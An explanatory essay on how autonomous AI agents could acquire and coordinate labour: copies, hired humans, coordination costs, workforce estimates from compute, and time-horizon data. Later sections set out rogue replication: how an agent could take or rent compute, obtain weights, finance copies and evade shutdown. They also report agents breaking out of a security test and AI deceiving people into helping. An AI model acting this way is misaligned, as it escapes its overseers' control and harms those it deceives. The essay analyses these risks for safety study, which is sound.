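# How autonomous AI agents could acquire and coordinate labour at scale

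## What it means for an AI agent to have workers

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a computer terminal or a payment account. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent asked to repair a faulty program reads the code, changes a line, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents more briefly as models "autonomously using tools in a loop", a definition the software developer Simon Willison quotes with approval.

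The model is a file of numbers, called weights, that its developers set by training. Any computer powerful enough to load the file can run it, and each running instance is a copy. Many copies can run at once from the same file, each with its own task and its own record of the work so far. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and a copy can take into account only a limited number of tokens at a time, called its context. Every token takes computation, so the supply of inference compute (the computing power used to run a trained model rather than to train it) limits how many copies can work and for how long, much as a wage budget limits a human workforce.

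An agent has workers when others carry out tasks it sets and it can use what they produce. These workers may be copies of the agent's own model, people, or agents that belong to somebody else. Economists and AI safety researchers have begun to ask how large such a workforce could become. The strongest claim is that agents could direct more skilled labour than any human organisation has had, and coordinate it better.

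### Three sources of labour

Adding a second copy of a model takes only the inference compute to run it, whereas a hospital that needs a second surgeon has to find someone with years of training and outbid other employers. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, an economic model of firms that contain both people and AI, treat this as one of the two most important differences between human and AI labour, along with how well each coordinates. It makes recruitment almost trivial. In *Agensh* (2026), for example, a system that runs up to 1,024 agents on a shared goal, every worker starts from the same written instructions apart from an identification number. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers,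 once AI does expert-level research at about today's running costs.

People can do things that software cannot, such as signing for a parcel or handling a laboratory sample. An agent with a payment account can hire them, and an agent that writes persuasive messages may also deceive them into helping. Designers of agent systems are already considering human help, whether paid or voluntary. *The Era of Agentic Organization* (2025) describes a language model that learns to act as an organiser and assign subtasks. The paper proposes a "Human-as-Worker" arrangement as a next step, in which the AI sends a person a task that needs human judgment, such as verifying a conclusion.

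Agents that belong to others run on somebody else's computers, usually at somebody else's expense. *From Skills to Talent* (2026) describes a group of agents that is organised like a company and draws its workers from a "Talent Market" of agents with different abilities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines agents that deal with one another across organisational boundaries, for instance when a customer's personal agent uses a company's service portal.

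Each source of labour has a weakness. Copies of the agent run on the same model, so they can make the same mistake. People are slow, want pay and may talk to the police. An agent that belongs to somebody else already has instructions, and its owner can change them or switch the agent off.

### Coordination as five acts

Extra workers help only if someone divides the job, assigns the parts, tells each worker what it needs to know, checks the results and merges them. For example, a British tennis club might ask an agent for a website where members can book courts, and the agent might launch four copies of itself to build it.

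The lead agent first divides the job into a database of bookings, the rules on who may book and when, the pages that members see, and the reminder emails. These parts are hard to build separately, because the rules depend on what is in the database and the pages have to display what the rules allow. Anthropic's *Multi-agent research system*, a post of June 2025, gives such dependencies as a reason groups of agents suited research better than most programming. It adds that agents were then "not yet great at coordinating and delegating to other agents in real time".

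Next the lead agent assigns the parts and writes a brief for each copy. According to ZenML's summary, *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude*, Anthropic advises that a brief needs an objective, a format for the result, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits. With vaguer briefs, agents duplicated work and left gaps. On the tennis site, two copies might both write the code that checks whether a court is free, while none writes the code that cancels a booking. Designs differ in how they divide work among agents. *The AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development Manifesto* (2026) puts a supervisor agent over specialists for requirements, tests, review and knowledge, whereas the workers in *Agensh* are interchangeable. *The Era of Agentic Organization* (2025) envisages that any worker could become a sub-organiser with its own team, which would give the group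 a hierarchy much like a firm's.

Now suppose that the copy working on the database stores every booking in Greenwich time, while the copy working on the pages assumes the time on the clubhouse clock. Unless one sends the other a message about it, every summer booking will show up an hour early. But each message takes up room in the recipient's context. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an essay that draws on a single real incident, Garg (2026) argues that a helper is valuable mainly for what it keeps out of the lead agent's context, and only secondarily for its speed. The number of pairs who might need to talk also grows faster than the number of workers, from one pair with two workers to 190 with twenty. Imas and colleagues compare human teams of these two sizes. Two people can hold a whole software design in mind, while twenty in subteams spend their time in meetings, lose meaning in handoffs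 and drift towards goals of their own.

A copy checks the parts by, for example, trying to book one court twice. Such tests find many faults, but they miss any misunderstanding that the builder and tester share. The club might allow bookings "a week ahead", meaning until the end of the following week. If every copy reads this as seven days, the wrong code passes. This is a correlated failure, in which many copies make the same mistake because they share a model. A human team would be more likely to include someone who asks the committee what it meant.

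Finally, the lead agent merges the parts into one working site, which exposes the clock error if nobody caught it sooner. The lead agent then has to decide which part to change and send the work back, so a failed merge leads to new rounds of briefs, messages and tests.

Coordination cost is the effort spent on these five acts instead of on the code. Software can do some of this work. *Agensh* supplies dispatch, messaging, a shared workspace and ways to recover when workers fail, and leaves how they cooperate to the written instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that human management structures rest on human constraints that agents may not share. Whether agents should work under managers at all is therefore an open question.

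### Bostrom and Ngo on collectives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described something like this workforce in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, years before anyone could build it. His "collective superintelligence", as EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives the definition, consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Companies come closest today, but Bostrom kept the term for systems much more powerful than any present human group, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*

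*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, explains why digital minds would work well as a collective. A collective does best at tasks that split into parallel parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. Digital minds could in principle multiply without limit, share memories in some designs, and have well-aligned goals because they are duplicates. The guide's own notes add that extra members do not always help much, since ten people searching the internet for one fact find it only a little sooner than one person does.

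In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) argued that even developers who train a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, will have strong incentives to copy it many times and let the copies share new knowledge. Each member of this collective could play several roles, unlike a narrow service, and the collective could redesign how its members work together. He compared it to humanity as chimpanzees experience it. No single human was clever enough to take over the world, and the trouble for chimpanzees came from millions of people with a shared culture. *AGI safety from first principles*, a longer work he wrote the same year, lists replication, cultural learning and recursive improvement as the interactions between AGIs that will be important on the way to superintelligence.

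Ngo is less sure than Bostrom about a collective's goals. Its members may have different goals, which would make it less single-minded than one equally able system, though competition between them could also push the group towards dangerous behaviour. This matters for present agents too, because copies with identical weights may not share the same goals once they have different instructions and histories.

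Researchers at Google DeepMind have since taken up the idea. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) suggests that general ability may first appear in coordinated groups of agents that individually lack it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists large collectives of agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, which it informally describes as a system more capable than large organisations of humans.

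### Three conditions and the human yardsticks

A group of AI agents could outperform every firm and army in one respect and fall short in another, so its quantity of labour, skill and coordination should each be compared separately with those of large human organisations. The claim about agent labour holds in full only if the same group meets the conditions on all three.

To meet the quantity requirement, agents would have to direct more worker-equivalents at once than any human organisation has employed. A worker-equivalent is the amount of agent activity needed to produce what one skilled person produces in a working day. Counting copies would mislead because one copy may do a day's work in minutes while another may produce nothing useful.

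The largest human employers are defence ministries. In Statista's ranking for 2022, as reported in IBEF's *India's Defence Ministry world's biggest employer, says Statista report*, India's ministry had 2.92 million people, including reservists and civilian staff, and the United States Department of Defense had 2.91 million. China's People's Liberation Army had over 2.5 million, excluding civilian posts. Statista's *The World's Biggest Employers* gives a slightly higher figure for India, 2.99 million. HRKatha notes that the ranking left out a figure of about 6.8 million for China's Central Military Commission because it was too inaccurate. Walmart (2026), the largest company in the ranking, reports about 2.1 million employees. The top figure has changed little since the World Economic Forum's *World's 10 biggest employers* (2015), which put the US Department of Defense first with over 3.2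 million. About three million people is therefore a fair benchmark for the largest human employer, though the figure for China is uncertain.

The Manhattan Project's total headcount is the wrong bar for skilled labour. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to put the project, which built the first atomic bombs, at 125,310 active employees at its peak in June 1944. The US Department of Energy's history, *Manhattan Project*, gives 130,000. Statista's *Manhattan Project personnel June 1944* shows that the vast majority worked in construction and only a small share in research and development. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand people at most, according to Wellerstein's graph. A few thousand agents able to do that kind of work would therefore match Los Alamos in number. They would not match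 the whole project, because most of the other 120,000 people built and ran plants, and agents could replace them only by controlling machines or hiring people.

Copies do have a staffing advantage over human workers, because they do not resign and a replacement copy starts with the same training. The Manhattan Project took 22 months to reach peak employment, and it made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946 because people kept leaving. Turnover among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site, averaged 20 per cent a month.

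The condition on skill also covers how long a task a worker can complete. Researchers measure this by a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A million copies that can each do an hour's work cannot complete a project of several months unless somebody can divide it into hour-long pieces and combine the results.

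Imas and colleagues distinguish coordination from competence. More competent workers raise output per worker at every size of organisation, while better coordination affects how well output per worker holds up as the organisation grows. In their account, output per worker falls as human organisations grow because attention and memory are finite, because much knowledge is unspoken and some is lost in each handoff, and because employees pursue their own careers. Copies of one model might avoid these problems, since they share weights, can pass on their complete working state and can pursue a common objective. They would have an advantage only if a group of agents lost less output to coordination problems than a human organisation of the same size. Imas and colleagues leave open whether AI will reach the point where output per worker keeps rising with size, and they judge current models "still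 fairly poor at coordinating".

### Who directs the work

Ordinarily, an agent recruits workers as its instructions allow. For example, when the tennis club asks for a website, the agent launches four copies of itself to build it, and the club pays the bill and can stop the work. Harm in such cases comes mainly from mistakes, which a larger workforce can multiply.

An agent may also act outside its instructions and use workers for a purpose that nobody responsible for it chose. Chan and colleagues cite the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a security test but instead coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an agent has to hide the extra labour from its operator or find computing power elsewhere, and it loses its workers if the operator notices in time.

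A small group of people who use agents in place of staff faces neither problem, because its computing power may be lawful and fully paid for. The agents let the group act without other people's consent. A minister who plans to seize power normally needs officers, clerks and engineers, any of whom can refuse or warn others. Chan and colleagues argue that automating key state functions could reduce the human support such a seizure requires, and that checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by misaligned AI and takeover by whoever controls the AI as separate dangers. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, since a company that rents out computers may know only that an account is paying to run a great many copies of an AI.

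## How many workers a given amount of computing power can run

A developer's chips can generate a limited number of tokens per day. Dividing that number by the tokens one worker-equivalent needs per day gives the largest agent workforce the chips could sustain. Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of top researchers on this calculation, which they work through in a supplement to their September 2026 paper.

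They put the supply of one developer, OpenAI, at about 10¹³ (ten trillion) tokens a day. For the demand they use RE-Bench, a test in which AI models and human experts attempt the same AI research problems. Models wrote 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. This gives

10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million researchers. Because the tokens per researcher-day could be ten times higher or lower, their range runs from 2 million to 200 million. The bottom of the range is about the size of Walmart's workforce, and the central figure is nearly seven times that of the largest defence ministry.

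### The calculation behind the estimate

The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an October 2025 essay by Denain, Ho and Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The essay estimates OpenAI's supply of tokens in two ways, the first of which starts from the hardware. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip for AI, and that about 480,000 of these ran models while the rest were used for training and experiments. The essay estimates that chips running a model reach 5 to 30 per cent of their top speed, which gives about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

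The second way starts from usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each comes to 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for customers who connect their own software to the models brings the total to 20 trillion. The paper's median estimate, which combines both approaches, is 19 trillion, nearly twice what Chan and colleagues assumed a year later.

The number of tokens in a day's work is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens over eight hours, which would imply 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may not be equivalent to a token of human thought, so a second method uses software tasks that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had timed people on. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a working day, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers.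 The combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. This implies about 2.7 million tokens per worker per day, five times the number in the later paper, which is why the estimated number of workers is lower.

Other estimates are also below 20 million. Milkweed's blog post *Compute as People* estimates that half an hour on one H100 replaces an hour of expert labour on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes four chip-hours, and OpenAI's 480,000 chips could sustain about 2.9 million workers. Another blog post, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), estimates 6.8 million for the whole world. One of its three methods divides the industry's revenue, about $90 billion a year, by the monthly cost of a worker's tokens, so it reflects what customers buy rather than what the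 chips could produce at full capacity. Epoch AI gets a far lower number by comparing chips with brains. It calculates that OpenAI's hardware amounted to about 100,000 people if a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

The rough agreement on a few million is weaker evidence than it looks because the calculations share inputs. For example, Milkweed and Chan et al. both draw on RE-Bench.

### What an expert would cost to run

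These estimates describe work that present models can do, and Epoch AI warns that its 7 million could not do the jobs of 7 million people. Chan and colleagues are interested in a later system that matches top researchers, so they have to assume that it would need no more computing power to run than today's models. This assumption is the most uncertain part of their estimate.

There are good reasons to expect each worker to need more computing power than this. Epoch AI counts two operations per token for each parameter (a number in the model's weights) that the model uses, so a model with ten times as many active parameters would support a tenth as many workers on the same chips. Harder problems may also take longer chains of reasoning. Long contexts slow a model down too, because the speed at which chips fetch data from memory then limits how fast it writes. If an expert-level system needed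 ten times the computation per token and five times the tokens for a day's work (both numbers are invented), the 20 million researchers would shrink to 400,000, far fewer than the largest human employers have.

However, the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Cottier and colleagues, who found that the price of matching a fixed score, such as GPT-4's on a mathematics test, fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. At those rates, the fifty-fold handicap in the example would disappear within seven months to two years. So the assumption could be badly wrong when the first expert-level system appears and about right soon afterwards.

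The estimate also assumes that the agents can use all of a developer's inference compute. Most of this compute now serves customers, so the developer would lose revenue by reassigning it to the agents. An agent working outside its instructions would control far less compute.

### Correcting for failure

Tokens spent on failed work produce nothing, so the count of workers has to allow for failure. METR's measure of reliability is the 50 per cent time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). To get from this to other task lengths, the simplest assumption is that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then

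S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours. The formula puts such a model's chance of success at 63 per cent on an eight-hour task and 10 per cent on a 40-hour one.

The drop is steep because a 40-hour task amounts to five eight-hour pieces in a row, and 0.63 to the fifth power is about 0.10. If someone could check each piece perfectly and have the failed ones redone, each piece would take 1.6 attempts on average, and the whole job would take eight agent-days instead of five. That would recover most of the lost output, but only if each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. When copies of one model all fail on the same piece, more attempts use more tokens without finishing it.

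The formula overestimates how often models succeed at tasks shorter than their 50 per cent horizon (T₅₀). It implies that a model's 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 × T₅₀. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a result METR researcher David Rein discusses in AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The formula predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes for that model, but METR measured 27. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50 per cent horizon and 25 minutes for the 80 per cent horizon, where the formula predicts 44. Models fail at many short tasks, apparently because some tasks are beyond them regardless of length.

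For tasks longer than the horizon, the error may be in the opposite direction. METR fits a curve on which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time task length doubles. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two measured horizons imply that the odds fall by about a third per doubling. A model with a 12-hour horizon and a curve of the same shape would succeed on 56 per cent of eight-hour tasks and 33 per cent of 40-hour tasks. METR has too few 40-hour tasks to determine whether the success rate at that length is closer to 10 or 33 per cent.

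The shape of the curve is disputed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's horizon can therefore jump from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A small change in success rates could also move an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes a long way, so the gap between 27 and 93 minutes should be interpreted cautiously.

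### The latest horizons and ordinary work

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a discussion of METR's revised measurements of January 2026, puts the growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. By June, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR had found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Estimates close to that limit are very uncertain, partly because METR often has to guess how long people would need for its longest tasks. Cotra reports a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate.

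ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such guesses matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people differ from one another. A 12-hour horizon might then really be 5 hours or 28, and the chance of completing a day's work 35 or 82 per cent. Estimates of the number of workers depend on the horizon, which is less reliable than the doubling time.

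*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that METR added in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains in some abilities but weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Running more copies would have helped only if some of them could produce a useful design.

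Success rates in ordinary work are lower than the benchmark horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46 per cent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. Agents did well at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) and badly at writing code for the systems that run models (25 per cent). Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 also found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from OpenAI's and Google's data that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of research task an AI can handle, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's rates still rose sharply within the year, and staff may have given agents harder work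 as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

If AI systems succeed at a day's research 35 per cent of the time, Chan and colleagues' 20 million researchers become 7 million, provided somebody can pick out the successes at no cost. That is still more than twice the workforce of the largest human employer. But if an expert-level system cost two and a half times as much to run as today's and failed as often, the number would drop below three million.

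### What a day of agent work costs

In October 2025, Epoch AI put the cost of an hour of debugging by GPT-5 at $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. Milkweed likewise puts the cost of using models at less than a tenth of an engineer's for tasks that models complete reliably.

Newer figures from real research are less favourable. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day in October 2026, 62 per cent more than in September, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that agents now run for a total of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from 0.5. If the $2,400 and the 5.7 days describe the same typical researcher, an agent's eight-hour day costs about $420, or $53 an hour, which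 is within the range of an engineer's pay. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than the list price, and an agent may do more work in an hour than a person does.

The same bill suggests that the figure of 500,000 tokens per researcher-day may be too low. At the $10 per million tokens that Epoch AI used for GPT-5, $420 would buy 42 million tokens. The actual number may be lower, because part of the money pays for text that agents read and newer models may cost more per token. Even so, 42 million would have to fall eightfold to come within the range that Chan and colleagues allow, unless an agent does several researcher-days of work in a day.

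Agents can cost more than people and still be worth the money. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic demonstration of April 2026 in which nine copies of Claude worked on an AI safety problem for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They recovered 97 per cent of the performance gap they were asked to close. Two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in a week, which would have cost $4,000 to $8,000 at an engineer's rates. The agents worked about ten times as many hours and cost at least twice as much. This was a single problem with a numerical score, so the agents could see whether they were making progress.

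Where no such score exists, people have to do the checking, and their time can cost more than the agent's. In an invented example, an agent costs $10 per attempt at an hour-long task and succeeds half the time, and a $100-an-hour engineer spends 15 minutes checking each attempt. Each success then costs $70, of which $50 pays for the engineer.

### Agents at work today

The agent workforces that developers report are much smaller than the theoretical ones. Anthropic published a count in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000. Running day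 and night, 30,000 agents would work as many hours as 90,000 people working eight-hour days, less than 0.5% of the 20 million researchers that Chan and colleagues calculate for OpenAI.

Running time is only a rough guide to output. Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If all of them came from these agents, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour, which could represent a great deal of work or very little. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, meaning it completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did none of the research and development without human involvement.

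According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October, and staff told it that research still advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public has to take much of this on trust.

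iXBT reports that by mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. People outside research are also giving agents longer jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, 70.2 per cent of individual users had asked the company's coding agent to do something that would take a person more than an hour.

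In a survey of 101 OpenAI research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months. Taken literally, this means six people with agents produce as much as ten without, so each person's agents add about two thirds of a colleague's output. At 5.7 agent-days per researcher, one agent-day would then be worth about an eighth of a worker-equivalent. The question was hypothetical, the respondents like the tools, and the survey and the agent-day figure may not cover the same staff, but the estimate suggests how far a count of running agents can overstate the labour they supply.

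### More workers from the same chips

A developer can enlarge its agent workforce without buying more chips. The number of workers equals the operations the chips perform per day, divided by the product of the operations per token and the tokens each worker uses per day. Halving the operations per token or the tokens per worker doubles the workforce. A smaller model that performs as well as its predecessor needs fewer operations per token, and a model that reaches the answer with less reasoning uses fewer tokens. Cottier and colleagues found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold per year. At those rates, the same spending would buy a hundred times as many workers in between eight months and just over two years. Part of the fall came from cheaper hardware, so the workforce would grow more slowly on a fixed set of chips. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States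 took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

Better training methods, by contrast, let a developer train a more capable model with the same computing power, which improves the workers without adding to their number. Chan and colleagues treat both kinds of progress alike, assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to software quality. They admit that this is questionable, since many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

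The gains could then feed on themselves, because the enlarged workforce would look for further savings. In their model, software quality A improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the amount of research labour, λ sets how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find. If agents do all the research and E grows in proportion to A, progress speeds up whenever the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

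Those inputs are shaky. For two of the three areas, the 90 per cent intervals for r extend well below 1, where progress would slow down instead. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6, which is hard to believe because λ already allows for duplicated effort and other losses from working in parallel. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and agents would compete with those experiments for the same chips. The estimates of r come from gains in training efficiency, but the number of workers depends on how much computing power a finished model needs to run.

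## How agents could pay for computing power and keep it

An agent acting outside its instructions has no chips of its own, so it has to take computing power from somebody or pay for it, and then keep people from switching it off. Researchers use the term "rogue replication" for agents running and multiplying on computing power that no responsible person controls.

### Where the computing power could come from

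The nearest source of computing power is the developer's own data centre, where the model's weights are already stored and the developer pays for the chips and electricity. A few extra copies might not be noticed there. For example, 30 unauthorised agents would add only 0.1 per cent to the 30,000 or so on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. But the developer can inspect whatever runs on its machines, and it could stop all the extra copies together once it found them.

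An agent could instead rent chips from a cloud company with money it had earned or stolen. It would look like an ordinary customer as long as its payments cleared and nobody asked who was behind the account. But it would need a steady income to keep paying the rent.

An agent that takes over other people's computers avoids paying rent, but the owners can take the machines back, and most computers aren't powerful enough to run a capable model. Even the smaller models tested in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) needed a data-centre chip to run.

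To run copies of a model outside the developer's premises, an agent also needs the model's weights. Developers keep the weights of their strongest models secret, so the agent would have to steal them or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The UK government AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones. An agent built on a closed model might therefore end up with workers less capable than itself if it relied on open-weight models.

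*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) uses that term for an agent that overcomes all these obstacles. Such an agent earns and spends its own money, has no fixed human sponsor, and treats each computer it rents as disposable. Because it can move or copy itself elsewhere, no single company or government could easily shut it down.

### METR's account of rogue replication

METR began work on this danger in 2023 under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation". According to *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), an agent would have to make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and use it to obtain computing power. It would also have to install its weights and supporting software on the new machines, and change its approach when a strategy failed. The copies could then pay for more copies, run faster or perhaps train a more capable successor. METR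 did not require the agent to be able to steal its own weights, since they could leak or a person could steal them.

METR tested these abilities separately. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes METR's first benchmark as 12 practical tasks that covered the key skills without running the whole process from start to finish. METR later published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), which, according to Air and colleagues, treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

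In a late 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR named rogue replication and the automation of AI research as the two developments most likely to come before a serious risk of AI takeover. It judged that OpenAI's models were very unlikely to manage rogue replication within six months. Even on a pessimistic projection, their 50 per cent time horizon would reach only about 13 and a half hours by April 2026, which METR considered too short for rogue replication. METR also expected agents to do worse in the real world than on its tests, especially with fraud investigators and police looking for them.

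The time-horizon part of that argument is out of date, because Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours is already longer than METR's pessimistic projection for OpenAI. The part about investigators and messy conditions still holds, because a model can do well on long programming tasks and still fail to keep a fraudulent account open.

Developers have stopped using replication as a test of whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first listed replication as a trigger for stricter security, demoted it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from its security thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays releases.

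*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) argued that the field was giving the danger of autonomous replication too little attention. Segerie wrote that once an agent can support itself and hide, eradicating it would take far too many resources, because it has to survive in only one place. A critic replied that the danger was overrated for models near human ability. He expected such agents to live at the fringes of society, fight off constant efforts to shut them down, and fall behind developers with far more computing power. He worried more about the millions of possibly misaligned models that people will deliberately put to work on sensitive tasks. He added that replication had entered the debate mainly as a benchmark, because it was easier to measure than the dangers it roughly tracks.

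The two positions are largely compatible. A group of agents could be very hard to eliminate and still be too small to compete with a developer. Its size depends on how fast it can grow.

### When a population of copies grows

Segerie reasoned that if a chip costs $1 an hour, an agent has to earn $1 an hour continuously to keep running. It can spend anything above that on more copies of itself. He expected something like exponential growth, probably followed by a plateau.

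Suppose each copy earns w dollars a day and costs c to run, and adding a copy costs k up front for equipment, deposits and setting up. At the end of a day, N copies have N(w − c) dollars left over, enough to add N(w − c)/k copies. The population therefore grows at a daily rate of

g = (w − c)/k.

In an invented example, each copy earns $60 a day, costs $50 a day to run and costs $1,500 to add. If the $10 daily surplus from each copy goes towards adding more, the population grows by 0.67 per cent a day and doubles in about 104 days.

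The doubling time is very sensitive to the margin. If earnings fell 13 per cent, from $60 to $52, it would rise to 520 days, and below $50 the copies could not pay their rent. The doubling time also depends on start-up costs. If adding a copy on a rented machine cost only $150, the original $10 margin would double the population in about 10 days.

If people find and shut down a fraction d of the copies each day, the growth rate falls to (w − c)/k − d. A copy in the first example needs 150 days to save enough to pay for another, so the population shrinks if copies survive for less than that on average.

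On the same figures, a self-financed population that started with 100 copies and doubled every 104 days would take a little over four years to reach three million, roughly the staff of the largest human employer. Its running costs would then be $150 million a day, or about $55 billion a year, more than half of the AI industry's estimated annual revenue of $90 billion. Cloud companies, banks and governments would probably notice well before then. Agents that rent their computing power could therefore outnumber the largest human workforce only if nobody responded to spending on that scale. They could match its output with fewer copies if each could do the work of several people.

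*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, has about 100,000 rogue instances running by November 2026 and a million by spring 2027, which implies a doubling about every six weeks. In November, 70 per cent of the instances do nothing but earn money, legally or illegally, while shutdowns slow their spread. A commenter on the scenario estimates a ceiling of a few million instances, because a model of about human ability would need so much hardware. The scenario assumes that agents can earn a reliable income, which is where the economics is least favourable to them.

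### Competition for the income

Rogue agents would have to compete for work with lawful companies running the same models. If a company can run a model for $50 a day, competition will push the price of the model's work down towards $50, and customers will have no reason to pay a rogue agent $60. The rogue agent's own costs would probably be higher than the company's, since it gets no bulk discount and has to spend effort on hiding. It also cannot sue a client who refuses to pay. At the market price, it might lose money on every day of work.

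Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, analyses a related problem with a mathematical model of an economy that contains AI machines. He looks for market equilibria, meaning sets of prices at which supply matches demand, and asks which are evolutionarily stable. An equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if, whenever the code of a small number of machines changes slightly, market forces stop those rogue machines from spreading. His analysis supports the idea that prices can limit rogue agents without police action. It gives less reason to think prices would limit agents that steal, because a market can restrain a machine only through what the machine has to buy and sell.

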